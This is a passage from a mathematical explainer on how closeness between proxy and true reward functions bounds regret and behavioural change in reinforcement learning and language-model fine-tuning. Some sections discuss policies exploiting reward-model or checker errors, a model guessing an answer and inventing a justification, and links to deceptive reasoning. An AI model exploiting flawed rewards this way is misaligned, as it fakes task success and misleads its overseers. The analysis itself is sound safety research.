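# When Similar Reward Functions Produce Similar Policies

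## What does it mean for two rewards, or two policies, to be close?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, a reward function scores what happened, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Engineers have used this method for board games and robot arms, and it is now a standard stage in building large language models.

The reward function for a board game is easy to write down, with one point for a win and none for a loss, but nobody can write one down for considerate driving or a helpful answer. Developers therefore train the program on an approximation, which may be a formula that covers part of what they want or a neural network that they fit to human judgments. This approximation is called the proxy reward, and the reward function that would capture what they want is called the true reward.

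We hope that training on a close approximation of the true reward yields a good program. Judging closeness requires a measure of distance between reward functions, and the obvious measure is a bad one. A good program could be one that earns nearly as much true reward as it could have, or one that acts much as it would have after training on the true reward, and a program can meet either standard without meeting the other.

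### States, actions and return

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the program picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The triple (s, a, s′) is a transition, and the reward function R attaches a number to every transition. A policy π is the program's rule for acting: the probability of each action in each state. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward at step t counts for γᵗ times its face value. The return of one run is then

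R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

and the expected return J(π) is the average return over all the runs that the policy and the environment can produce. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, split this calculation into a part that depends on the policy and a part that depends on the reward. The policy's part is the occupancy measure η, which records how often the policy makes each transition, with later visits discounted:

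η(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the transition at step t is (s, a, s′))

To get from here to the expected return, write the return as a sum over steps, average each step over the transitions that might occur there, and collect the terms that belong to the same transition. The factor in front of each R(s, a, s′) is exactly η(s, a, s′), so

J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′) = η · R

which is the dot product of two lists of numbers. Take an environment with a single state and two actions, both of which lead back to it. Action a pays 2, action b pays 1, γ is 0.9, and the policy picks a 70% of the time. The discounted steps add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the occupancy measure is 7 for a and 3 for b, and the expected return is 7 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 17. If someone edits the reward, the 7 and the 3 stay put as long as the policy does.

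### Language models as the one-step case

Fine-tuning a language model on human preferences is formally a much simpler problem than this. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes it as a degenerate decision process with one step. The prompt x is the state, the whole response y is the action, and the episode ends after a single score r(x, y), so there are no later rewards to discount. The occupancy measure of a prompt and response is the probability of the prompt times the probability π(y | x) that the model gives that response, and the expected return is the average score.

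The score usually comes from a reward model, a neural network that developers fit to human comparisons between pairs of responses. The standard assumption, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that a person's chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), which a logistic curve turns into a probability. Such a model has errors, and a policy that maximizes its score without restraint may end up exploiting them. So developers pick a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood after supervised training on good examples, and maximize

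average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy piles probability onto responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The weight β sets the price of leaving. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

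π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best penalized policy is the reference policy with its odds adjusted according to reward. If one response scores β points more than another, its odds relative to the other are e (about 2.7) times what they were under the reference policy.

Some current training omits the penalty. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), which covers tasks whose answers a simple rule can score, follows other recent work in setting β to zero.

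The one-step picture also simplifies how models write. A model produces a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out a mismatch in standard practice, where developers fit the reward model as though the response were a single action but then optimize over individual tokens. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), typical implementations apply the score at the end of the response and spread the KL penalty across the tokens. The two views agree on the total for a finished response, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. They stop agreeing when the model becomes an agent that calls tools and reads the results, because its actions then influence which states come next, and this requires the general multi-step theory.

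### Lost reward and changed behavior

Regret is the true reward lost by using policy π₂ instead of π₁, where π₁ is usually the best policy. It equals J(π₁) − J(π₂), with J computed from the true reward. Behavioral divergence is how much the two policies' response probabilities differ. Measures of it include KL divergence and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Total variation ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never give the same response.

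Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which are both correct and differ only slightly in wording. Their true rewards are 1 and 0.999. One policy always gives A and the other always gives B. The total variation distance between the policies is 1, the maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite, but the second policy's regret is only 0.001.

Now suppose that the prompt asks for a drug dose. A is the right dose, with true reward 1, and B is a lethal one, with true reward −1,000. The first policy gives B once in a thousand times, and the second gives it once in a hundred. The total variation distance between them is 0.009 and the KL divergence of the second from the first is about 0.014, so they would count as the same under nearly any test of similarity. Their expected returns are −0.001 and −9.01, so the second policy has a regret of about 9 relative to the first.

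With two responses, the size of the regret is the gap in probability times the gap in true reward. Behavioral divergence measures only the first factor. If the best and worst policies are 1,001 apart, a loss of 9 is 0.9% of that range, and some of the theorems on reward distance measure regret as this kind of fraction. This is sensible when the scale of the reward is arbitrary, but it can make a rare disaster look negligible, so it matters whether a theorem bounds the absolute regret or the fraction.

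In a more extreme version of the first example, the true reward gives A and B the values 1 and 0.999, and a proxy gives them 0.999 and 1. The two reward functions differ by only 0.001 on each response, but the best policy for the true reward always gives A, and the best policy for the proxy always gives B. A guarantee that close rewards lead to small regret still holds, because always giving B loses only 0.001 of true reward. But a guarantee that close rewards lead to similar optimal behavior fails, and no better choice of distance can fix this without a further assumption about ties or about how training works.

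A KL penalty acts directly on behavior, but it does not by itself limit harm. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyzes training against an imperfect automatic checker, shows that the penalty bounds how far the policy moves under idealized training that starts at the reference policy. The penalty does not control the direction of the move, because it is computed from the two policies alone, without information about which answers are correct. The probability of exploiting the checker's mistakes stays small if the reference policy is already unlikely to exploit them and the bound on the KL divergence is tight, and both conditions are necessary for this argument.

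### Why raw numerical distance misleads

If we treat reward functions as lists of numbers, one per transition, the Euclidean distance between them is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Skalse and colleagues give two examples. Multiplying R by 100 multiplies every expected return by 100, so the ranking of policies stays the same, yet the distance between R and 100R is 99 times the length of R. The reward functions 0.001R and −0.001R are only 0.002 times the length of R apart, but they rank policies in opposite orders, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. By Euclidean distance, the first pair is 49,500 times further apart than the second.

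Positive scaling is the simplest change that preserves the order of policies by reward alone, but it can still change the behavior that training produces. With a KL penalty at fixed β, the scale of the reward determines how far the policy moves from the reference policy. If β is 1, the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and A scores one point more than B, then the best penalized policy gives A 73% of the time. If the scores are multiplied by 100, it gives A almost always.

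Adding a bonus to a reward is a less obvious change. Researchers did this in the 1990s to speed up learning and sometimes got strange results. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist earned a bonus for riding toward a goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles, 20 to 50 meters in radius, around the starting point. In a toy version of the problem, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step forward adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together give (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so without discounting, a policy that moves back and forth forever earns more than any policy that reaches the goal.

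Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found the cure, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition. This is potential shaping. Over the first three steps of a run, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears twice in the sum, with opposite signs and the same discount, so it cancels. After n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term goes to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, the negative of the average potential of the starting state. This preserves the order of all policies, including the suboptimal ones. In the toy problem, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road keep the bonus of 3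 for a step forward but subtract 3 for a step back, so a lap has a total reward of −2, as it did without bonuses.

Adding the same constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that setting the potential Φ to c/(γ − 1) in every state has this effect. When γ is 0.9, for example, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to the reward for each transition.

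Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other addition to the reward can make a suboptimal policy look best unless one assumes something more about the environment. If one assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed, another change is harmless too. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) define it in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* as redistribution over next states. Suppose that pressing a button leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and that each room gives a reward of 1. If the rewards are changed to 5 for the first room and −3 for the second, the average is still 1, and since the policy controls only the button and not the room, no policy's expected return changes. Redistribution also allows any reward on transitions that never happen. The probabilities need to stay fixed because, if the first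 room starts to come up nine times in ten, the original reward for pressing the button still averages 1 but the altered one averages 4.2.

In a given environment, two reward functions order all policies identically exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate proved this result, and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues build on it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that when training adds a bonus for randomness, which amounts to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy, shaping and redistribution leave the trained policy unchanged but scaling changes it.

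Most directions in reward space are harmless. An environment with 32 states and 4 actions, a size used in the *STARC* experiments, has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 possible transitions, and its reward function assigns a number to each. Removing the directions that correspond to shaping and redistribution leaves 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions. Euclidean distance counts differences across all 4,096 dimensions, including the harmless ones.

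For language models in the one-step setting, the list is shorter. The policy stays the same if we add to the score any number f(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. In the exact solution above, this multiplies both the term for each response and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues therefore treat reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent. Human comparisons can't be used to distinguish them either, because the probability of each verdict depends on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and f(x) cancels there too. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons could differ by 10 points on every response to one prompt and by −50 on every response to another, and still produce the same policy.

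Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues extend the equivalence to individual tokens, where it becomes potential shaping with no discount. If the potential of a finished response is zero, the shaping terms telescope to minus the potential of the prompt, which is again a constant for each prompt. When an agent works over many turns, adding the same bonus to every action in some later state can change the optimal policy, because the agent can steer toward that state to collect the bonus.

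### Three ways to check a learned reward

The easiest check is to hold back some of the human judgments as a test set and count how often the reward model gets them right. This measures accuracy on the kind of data in the test set. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes a mismatch between that kind of data and the responses a language model produces after training. The reward model learns from responses that the reference policy wrote, possibly to different prompts from those that matter later, and training then moves the policy toward different responses. A reward model can be accurate on the reference policy's responses but inaccurate on the trained policy's. A test set collected before policy training can't sample the trained policy's responses because they don't exist yet.

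Another check is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how well it performs. This measures what one cares about, but it takes a lot of computation, and Gleave and colleagues show that it can be wrong in both directions. A good reward function looks bad if the training algorithm fails, and a bad one can look good. Suppose the user ranks three places A, B, C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on it goes to A, so the learned reward looks good. If A is closed off after deployment, the policy goes to C, the place the user likes least.

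One can also skip the training and compare the learned reward with the true one directly. This requires a pseudometric, which is like an ordinary distance except that two different objects can be at distance zero, as R and 100R should be. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC ignores differences due to scaling and shaping, and STARC also ignores those due to redistribution. Direct comparison requires the true reward, which is seldom available outside benchmarks, though a reward model fitted to a much larger set of human data can stand in for it. The environment also matters. A distance that ignores the transition probabilities can give a regret bound for many environments at once, but it can't be used to determine how much regret a given difference will cause in any one of them. Gleave and colleagues give the extreme case of an environment that jumps to a random state whatever the program does. All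 policies there have the same expected return, so the regret is zero for any two reward functions, however far apart they are.

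## If two rewards never differ by much, how much can go wrong?

In the strictest sense, a proxy reward is close to the true reward if the two differ by at most a small ε on every transition, including those no sensible policy would make. For a language model, this covers every response it could write, including gibberish, so nobody can check the condition case by case. The condition is still a good place to start, because a guarantee that fails under it will also fail under any weaker assumption.

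The assumption is enough to limit the loss of true reward, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### The bound on lost reward

Let R be the true reward and R̂ the proxy, and let J(π) and Ĵ(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under R and R̂. Let π* be the best policy for R and π̂ the best policy for R̂. We want to bound the regret, J(π*) − J(π̂).

1. Take any single policy π and compute its return under both rewards. Expected return is the dot product of the occupancy measure with the reward, so the two returns differ by η · (R − R̂). No entry of R − R̂ is larger than ε in size, and the entries of η add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). So J(π) and Ĵ(π) are at most ε/(1−γ) apart.

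2. Since π̂ is the best policy for the proxy, Ĵ(π̂) is at least as large as Ĵ(π*).

3. Now go from the true return of π* to the true return of π̂ by way of the proxy:

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε/(1−γ)

The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1−γ). The factor of 2 is there because the proxy return can be too low for π* and too high for π̂. For a language model that gives one response and receives one score, the occupancy measure adds up to 1, so the regret is at most 2ε.

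Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the regret is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 2. Moving γ closer to 1 raises both numbers by the same factor. At γ = 0.999, the regret is at most 20 out of 1,000, which is still 2%.

That 2% is a share of the largest return that rewards between 0 and 1 could produce, and in many environments the best achievable return is far smaller. Suppose a goal is 100 steps away, and reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while every other step gives 0. With γ at 0.99, walking straight to the goal earns a return of 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. Now suppose the proxy also gives 0.01 for every step spent standing still. It is within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere, but under the proxy, standing still forever earns 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is more than 0.37. The best policy for the proxy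 therefore never moves and earns no true reward. Its loss of about 0.37 is within the bound of 2, even though that is the largest true return any policy could earn.

Singh and Yee (1994) warn in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that a small loss in discounted return does not necessarily mean a policy nearly succeeded. If the discount factor is small enough, a policy that never reaches the goal may have almost the same discounted return as one that goes straight there.

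### Reaching the bound, and stopping short of the best policy

The bound can't be lowered without further assumptions. The earlier environment, with a single state and two actions that both lead back to it, shows why. With γ at 0.99, action a has a true reward of 0.51 and b has 0.49, so always taking a gives a return of 51 and always taking b gives 49. The proxy reward is 0.01 too low for a and 0.01 too high for b, so it is 0.50 for both. Always taking b is then one of the best policies for the proxy, and its regret is exactly 2. The tie isn't essential. If b has a true reward of 0.4901 and a proxy reward of 0.5001, b is the only best action under the proxy, and the regret is 1.99.

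Training rarely finds the best policy for the proxy. If it stops at a policy whose proxy return is δ below the best, step 2 can be off by up to δ, and the regret bound becomes 2ε/(1−γ) + δ. In the running example, if the best proxy return is 98 and training reaches 95, the regret is at most 2 + 3 = 5.

Developers seldom know δ, because they don't know the best possible proxy return. But they can still work out a minimum improvement over a policy they already have, since step 1 applies to every policy. If a reward model is never off by more than 0.1, and training raises a language model's average score by 0.5 over the reference policy, then its average true reward has risen by at least 0.3.

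The form of the bound goes back to Singh and Yee, who studied a slightly different error. Their program estimates, for every state, the best expected return available from there, and then takes whichever action looks best according to the estimates. Singh and Yee proved that if the estimates are off by at most v, the resulting policy loses at most 2γv/(1−γ), which tightened a result that Bertsekas published in 1987. They also covered immediate rewards that are off by at most ε, in which case the loss is at most

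(2γv + 2ε)/(1−γ)

With v = 0 this is the bound derived above. But training on a wrong reward also makes the program's estimates wrong by as much as ε/(1−γ), and substituting that for v gives 2ε/(1−γ)². In the running example this is 200, twice the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. The three-step argument gives a tighter bound because it compares the returns of actual policies under one fixed wrong reward, rather than treating the estimates as arbitrary numbers.

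Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the three-step argument for a learned model of an environment, where both the transition probabilities and the rewards may be wrong. When only the rewards are wrong, their limit on the error in a single policy's return reduces to ε/(1−γ), as in step 1. Wrong transition probabilities can cause much larger errors. If the rewards are exact but the next-state probabilities are off by 0.005 in total variation, the limit is 33 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, and Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches it. For a reward error of 0.01, the limit is only 1. A wrong reward affects only the step on which it occurs, whereas a wrong transition leads to a different state and may change everything the policy earns from there on.

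### Why optimal behavior can jump

Even so, π̂ may not act like π*, as in the earlier example of two almost equally good responses. Gleave and colleagues prove that as the EPIC distance between two rewards shrinks to zero, the returns of their optimal policies converge, but they don't prove that the policies themselves do.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, works out where the jumps come from. The analysis starts with the optimal value Q*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Let D be the largest difference between the optimal values for R and those for R̂. The immediate rewards differ by at most ε and the discounted futures by at most γD, so

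D ≤ ε + γD, and therefore D ≤ ε/(1−γ)

Optimal values therefore change smoothly with the reward, and halving ε halves the most they can move.

An optimal policy depends only on which of these values is largest. Xu proves that if every state has a single best action, and still has one after any sufficiently small change to the reward, then the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so its best token can't change gradually. Under Xu's conditions, the best token in each state therefore stays the same until the reward has changed by some definite amount.

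Continuity fails where two actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best. Xu's proof works backwards from values to rewards. It starts with the optimal values for the original reward and raises the value of a₂ by a tiny amount h. Any set of values is optimal for some reward function, which can be found by subtracting from each value γ times the expected best value in the next state. The resulting reward differs from the original by at most (1+γ)h, and under it a₂ is better than every other action. An optimal policy that took a₁ must now take a₂, however small h is.

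The policy still jumps if it splits ties evenly. Suppose m actions tie, so the policy takes each with probability 1/m. After the nudge it takes one action every time, and Xu calculates that the total variation distance between the old and new policies is (m−1)/m. This is 1/2 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten.

No other tie-breaking rule would help. If we slightly raise the reward for a₁ in one copy of the reward function and for a₂ in another, neither copy has a tie in that state, so a tie-breaking rule has no effect there. The two optimal policies always take different actions in that state, however close the copies are.

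Exact ties are common when a simple rule assigns the scores. A checker that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else scores all correct responses equally, whatever their length, format or reasoning. Exact ties are rare with a neural reward model because its scores have many decimal places, but small errors can still reorder responses that are nearly tied. If each score can be off by up to ε, any two responses whose true rewards differ by less than 2ε can swap order in the ranking.

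### When the best action stays best

Because optimal values change smoothly with the reward, the best action also stays the same if its lead is large enough. Suppose that in some state the best action under R leads every other action by more than 2ε/(1−γ) in optimal value. Replacing R with R̂ lowers the best action's value by at most ε/(1−γ) and raises any other action's value by at most the same amount, so the same action is still best. If the best action has this lead in every state, the two rewards have the same optimal policy and the regret is zero. By the same argument, an action that leads by more than 2ε/(1−γ) under the proxy is also best under the true reward. This version is more useful in practice because developers have the proxy and not the true reward.

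For a language model that receives one score per response, the lead has to exceed 2ε. In the earlier drug-dose example, the right dose leads the lethal one by 1,001 points, so the best policy for the proxy will give the right dose as long as the proxy is off by no more than 500 points.

With many steps the condition is much more demanding. In the running example the lead has to exceed 2, which is a lot for a single action. Suppose the program mistakenly stays in the same state for one step and then carries on as it would have. If V is the best value of that state and r is the reward for staying, the correct action leads by V − (r + γV) = (1−γ)V − r. This is at most 1, because V is at most 100 and r is at least 0, so at ε = 0.01 the condition can never rule out this kind of mistake.

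But the condition is stricter than necessary in such a case. An error of ε in the rewards changes r by at most ε and V by at most ε/(1−γ), so it changes (1−γ)V by at most ε. The lead therefore shrinks by at most 2ε, and a lead of more than 0.02 is enough. Most of the error cancels because both actions lead to the same future. The full 2ε/(1−γ) is necessary when the actions lead to separate futures, such as two rooms with no way back, because the proxy can then be too low on every step in one room and too high on every step in the other.

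When a policy chooses among whole responses, no single response is likely to have a clear lead, since moving a comma hardly affects the reward. But the argument also applies to groups of responses. Suppose the best answer that states the right dose is more than 2ε better than every answer that doesn't. Then it also has a higher proxy score than any of them, so the best policy for the proxy always states the right dose, even if a small change in the reward completely changes the wording. Xu proves more generally that a small change to the reward can remove actions from the set of best actions but can't add actions that were clearly worse.

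### Do flips between near-ties matter?

One objection is that these policy changes don't matter. Small reward errors only make the policy switch between actions of nearly equal value, and the regret bound already caps the total loss at 2ε/(1−γ). A Go player who has two winning moves can play either. Likewise, if the true reward of two responses is nearly the same, then by definition it hardly matters which one the model gives, and there is no value in requiring its behavior to be stable.

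This is correct if the reward captures everything people care about. Xu replies that the rewards used for language models usually don't, and that the user receives the response itself, whereas in Go the moves are only a means to winning. Xu writes the true reward as the sum of the training reward and a missing part. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and people would value sound reasoning at another 1. Response A reaches the right answer by valid steps. Response B guesses the right answer by luck and invents a justification. Both get 1 from the checker, but their true rewards are 2 and 1.

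Now suppose one version of the checker scores A at 1.001 and another scores B at 1.001. The two versions never differ by more than 0.001, so the policy trained on either one has a regret of at most 0.002 when measured by the other. But one policy always gives A and the other always gives B, and their true rewards differ by 1.

This example is consistent with the regret bound. The original checker gives B the correct reward and A a reward that is 1 too low, so its ε relative to the true reward is 1, and the bound allows a loss of 2. The two versions are close to each other, but both are far from the true reward. Close agreement between two reward models is therefore little evidence about anything they both leave out.

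Xu also gives a condition under which a policy that is optimal for an incomplete training reward certainly falls short of the best true return. This happens when, in some state the policy reaches, there is an action that is just as good for the training reward and would earn more of the part of the true reward that training leaves out. Switching to that action would leave the training reward unchanged, so training doesn't favor the switch. Xu uses this to explain why some models solve a problem correctly while ignoring the format, length or language that the user asked for.

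Developers can use the same sensitivity on purpose. If all correct answers tie, even a tiny penalty on length is enough, under exact optimization, to make the shortest correct answer the only best one. A bonus for a particular format works the same way. Xu suggests that this is why a model's style sometimes changes abruptly instead of gradually.

How much of this applies to real training is less certain. The theorems are about exactly optimal policies, and Xu proves that a bonus for randomness removes the jumps. The theorems show that some tiny change to the reward would flip the choice, but not that the errors in actual reward models do so. Xu connects the theory to published cases of deceptive reasoning and ignored instructions, and adds some perturbation experiments, but an incomplete reward could explain many of the published cases by itself. A policy can end up giving response B simply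 because the checker rewards it as much as A, even if no one has changed the reward. The discontinuity better explains cases where a model behaved well until a minor revision of the reward made it stop.

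## Does a penalty for leaving the starting model keep behavior similar?

Developers often train a language model with a KL penalty, which makes the best policy change continuously with the reward. In the earlier example of two correct responses, A and B, the proxy swaps the true rewards of 1 and 0.999, and without a penalty the best policy switches from always giving A to always giving B. With a penalty weight β of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the two equally often, the best policy gives A 50.25% of the time under the true reward and 49.75% under the proxy. But with β at 0.0001, those figures become 99.995% and 0.005%, so the policy still switches almost completely. The penalty therefore keeps behavior similar only if β is large enough relative to the error in the reward.

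### The best penalized policy

Fix one prompt x and leave it out of the notation. The penalized objective is then the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

and its exact solution, from earlier, is

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

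β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_β. So π_β is the only best policy, and any other policy scores lower by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_β. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) and *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both state this identity. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential formula to work on control theory by Todorov and by Kappen in the 2000s.

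### How far behavior can move

Suppose the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every response, and let π̂_β be the best penalized policy for the proxy, with the same β and reference policy. Switching to the proxy multiplies each exp(r(y)/β) by a factor between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β). Z is the average of these terms over the reference policy's responses, so it changes by a factor in the same range. In the worst case, both changes push a response's probability in the same direction, so its log-probability changes by at most 2ε/β.

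For total variation, let S be the set of responses that π̂_β gives more often than π_β does. The total variation distance is the amount by which the probability of S rises. The proxy can raise rewards inside S by at most ε and lower rewards outside it by at most ε, so the odds of S grow by a factor of at most exp(2ε/β). A given factor moves the probability most when S starts as far below one half as it ends above. It then goes from 1/(1 + exp(ε/β)) to exp(ε/β)/(1 + exp(ε/β)), and the difference between the two is

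tanh(ε/(2β))

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1.

If ε and β are both 0.1, the probability of any response can change by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4, and total variation can reach 0.46, enough to raise one style of answer from 27% of responses to 73%. If β is 0.01 with ε unchanged, the factor can reach 485 million and total variation 0.9999, so the two policies could put almost all their probability on different responses.

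For rare disasters, the limit on each response's probability is more useful than the limit on total variation. Suppose the policy trained on the true reward gives a lethal drug dose once in a million responses. With ε and β at 0.1, the policy trained on the proxy gives it at most 7.4 times in a million. A total variation limit of 0.46 alone would allow it to give the lethal dose almost half the time.

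The two policies resemble each other because both adjust the odds of the same reference policy, and similar rewards produce similar adjustments. They can be similar even if both are far from the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the same calculation only limits each policy's total variation from the reference to 0.99, out of a maximum of 1.

### Why the loss is quadratic in the error

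By the identity above, training on the proxy lowers the penalized objective by β · KL(π̂_β ‖ π_β). A small reward error ε changes the log-probabilities in proportion to ε/β. KL divergence grows with the square of these changes when they are small, so it is proportional to ε²/β², and the loss is proportional to ε²/β.

To get the constant, change the reward gradually from r to the proxy. Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence by 1/β² times an integral along this path. The integrand is the average squared reward error, with weights that add up to one half. The squared error is never more than ε², so the KL divergence is at most ε²/(2β²), and the loss is at most

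ε²/(2β)

When ε and β are both 0.1, the bound is 0.05. The shift from 27% to 73% causes a loss of 0.046, so the bound is nearly tight in that case. Halving the error ε divides the bound by four.

When β is 0.01, the quadratic bound is 0.5. The three-step argument for unpenalized rewards limits the loss to 2ε, or 0.2, and it still applies here because a policy's penalty is the same whichever reward we use. The quadratic bound is smaller only when ε is less than 4β.

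Hong and colleagues find the same pattern in algorithms that learn the reward as they go. If the best approximation of the true reward available to the algorithm has error ζ, their bound on the average loss per round includes a term proportional to ζ²/β that does not shrink as the algorithm collects more data.

All of this concerns the penalized objective, and the loss of true reward can be much larger. Suppose a good response has reward 1, a bad one has reward 0, and the reference policy gives the good one about once in 8,100 times. With β at 0.1, the best penalized policy for the true reward gives the good response 73% of the time. Optimizing instead for a proxy that scores the good response 0.1 too low and the bad one 0.1 too high, with the same penalty, lowers this to 27%. The average true reward falls by 0.46, but the penalized objective falls by only 0.046, because the second policy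 stays closer to the reference and so has a smaller penalty.

### The price of stability

Even with a perfect reward, the best penalized policy earns less true reward than the best possible policy. Suppose correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reference policy is right 1% of the time. The best penalized policy raises the odds of a correct answer from 1/99 to exp(1/β)/99. In the table below, the last column shows its accuracy under a perfect reward, and the middle two columns show the limits on behavior for a proxy with an error of up to 0.1.

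| β | Largest factor by which a response's probability can change | Largest total variation | Accuracy with a perfect reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.46 | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 485 million | 0.9999 | nearly 100% |

At β = 1, the two policies are almost identical, and both are nearly always wrong. On a harder problem, which the reference policy solves once in a million attempts, accuracy is only 2.2% even at β = 0.1.

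The effect on behavior is less severe than the last row suggests. If the proxy is off by at most 0.1, it still scores correct answers at least 0.8 higher than wrong ones, so at β = 0.01 both policies are right almost every time, though they may give entirely different correct answers.

Xu describes the penalty's drawback as a blurring of the policy, which spreads probability over responses nearly as good as the best one. If the reward function penalizes fabricated claims too lightly, some of that probability goes to responses that contain them.

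### Many steps

Xu proves a version for tasks with many steps, in which training adds a bonus of α times the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's choices, which amounts to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy. The proof follows the earlier one for optimal values, with a smoothed maximum, α log Σ exp(Q/α), in place of the value of the best next action. If every value moves by at most D, so does the smoothed maximum, and D is therefore again at most ε/(1−γ). The policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/α), and a change of D in the values changes them by at most D/(2α) in total variation. At each state, then, total variation is at most

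ε/(2α(1−γ))

When γ is 0, this limit is ε/(2α), slightly above the tanh bound. When γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, an α of 1 gives a limit of 0.5, and an α of 0.1 gives 5, which is too large to rule anything out. But with α at 1, the bonus can outweigh the task reward. With four actions, acting uniformly at random earns a bonus of log 4, or about 1.39, on every step, while the task reward is at most 1.

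A limit on the difference at each state can also allow a large difference over a whole run, because differences accumulate. If two policies differ by 0.01 at each of 500 steps, they may share as little as 0.7% of their probability over whole runs.

The loss identity also holds for tasks with many steps. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the loss as β times the KL divergence at each state the policy visits, with later visits discounted. Combining this with the limit on D gives a loss of at most ε²/(2β(1−γ)³). The guarantee that Hong and colleagues prove for many-step tasks also grows with the cube of the number of steps. When ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the quadratic bound is 50, while the ordinary linear bound is 2. So over long horizons, the quadratic bound is useful only for very small errors.

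A language model that receives one score at the end of its response avoids this growth, because the whole response counts as one action and the tanh bound covers all of it. The growth still affects an agent whose tools return unpredictable results.

### If training stops early

All of these bounds assume that training reaches the best penalized policy for whichever reward it uses. They also assume that the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every possible response, so they no longer apply if the proxy has one large error, even on a response the model almost never gives.

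The identity shows how much the first assumption matters. If training stops δ short of the best penalized objective, the policy's KL divergence from the best policy is δ/β. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Stopping 0.01 short at β = 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.1 and a total variation of at most 0.22. At β = 0.001, the same shortfall gives a KL divergence of 10, and the inequality no longer limits total variation. With a small penalty, two training runs on the same reward can both come very close to the best objective and still produce policies that behave differently.

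### What β do developers use?

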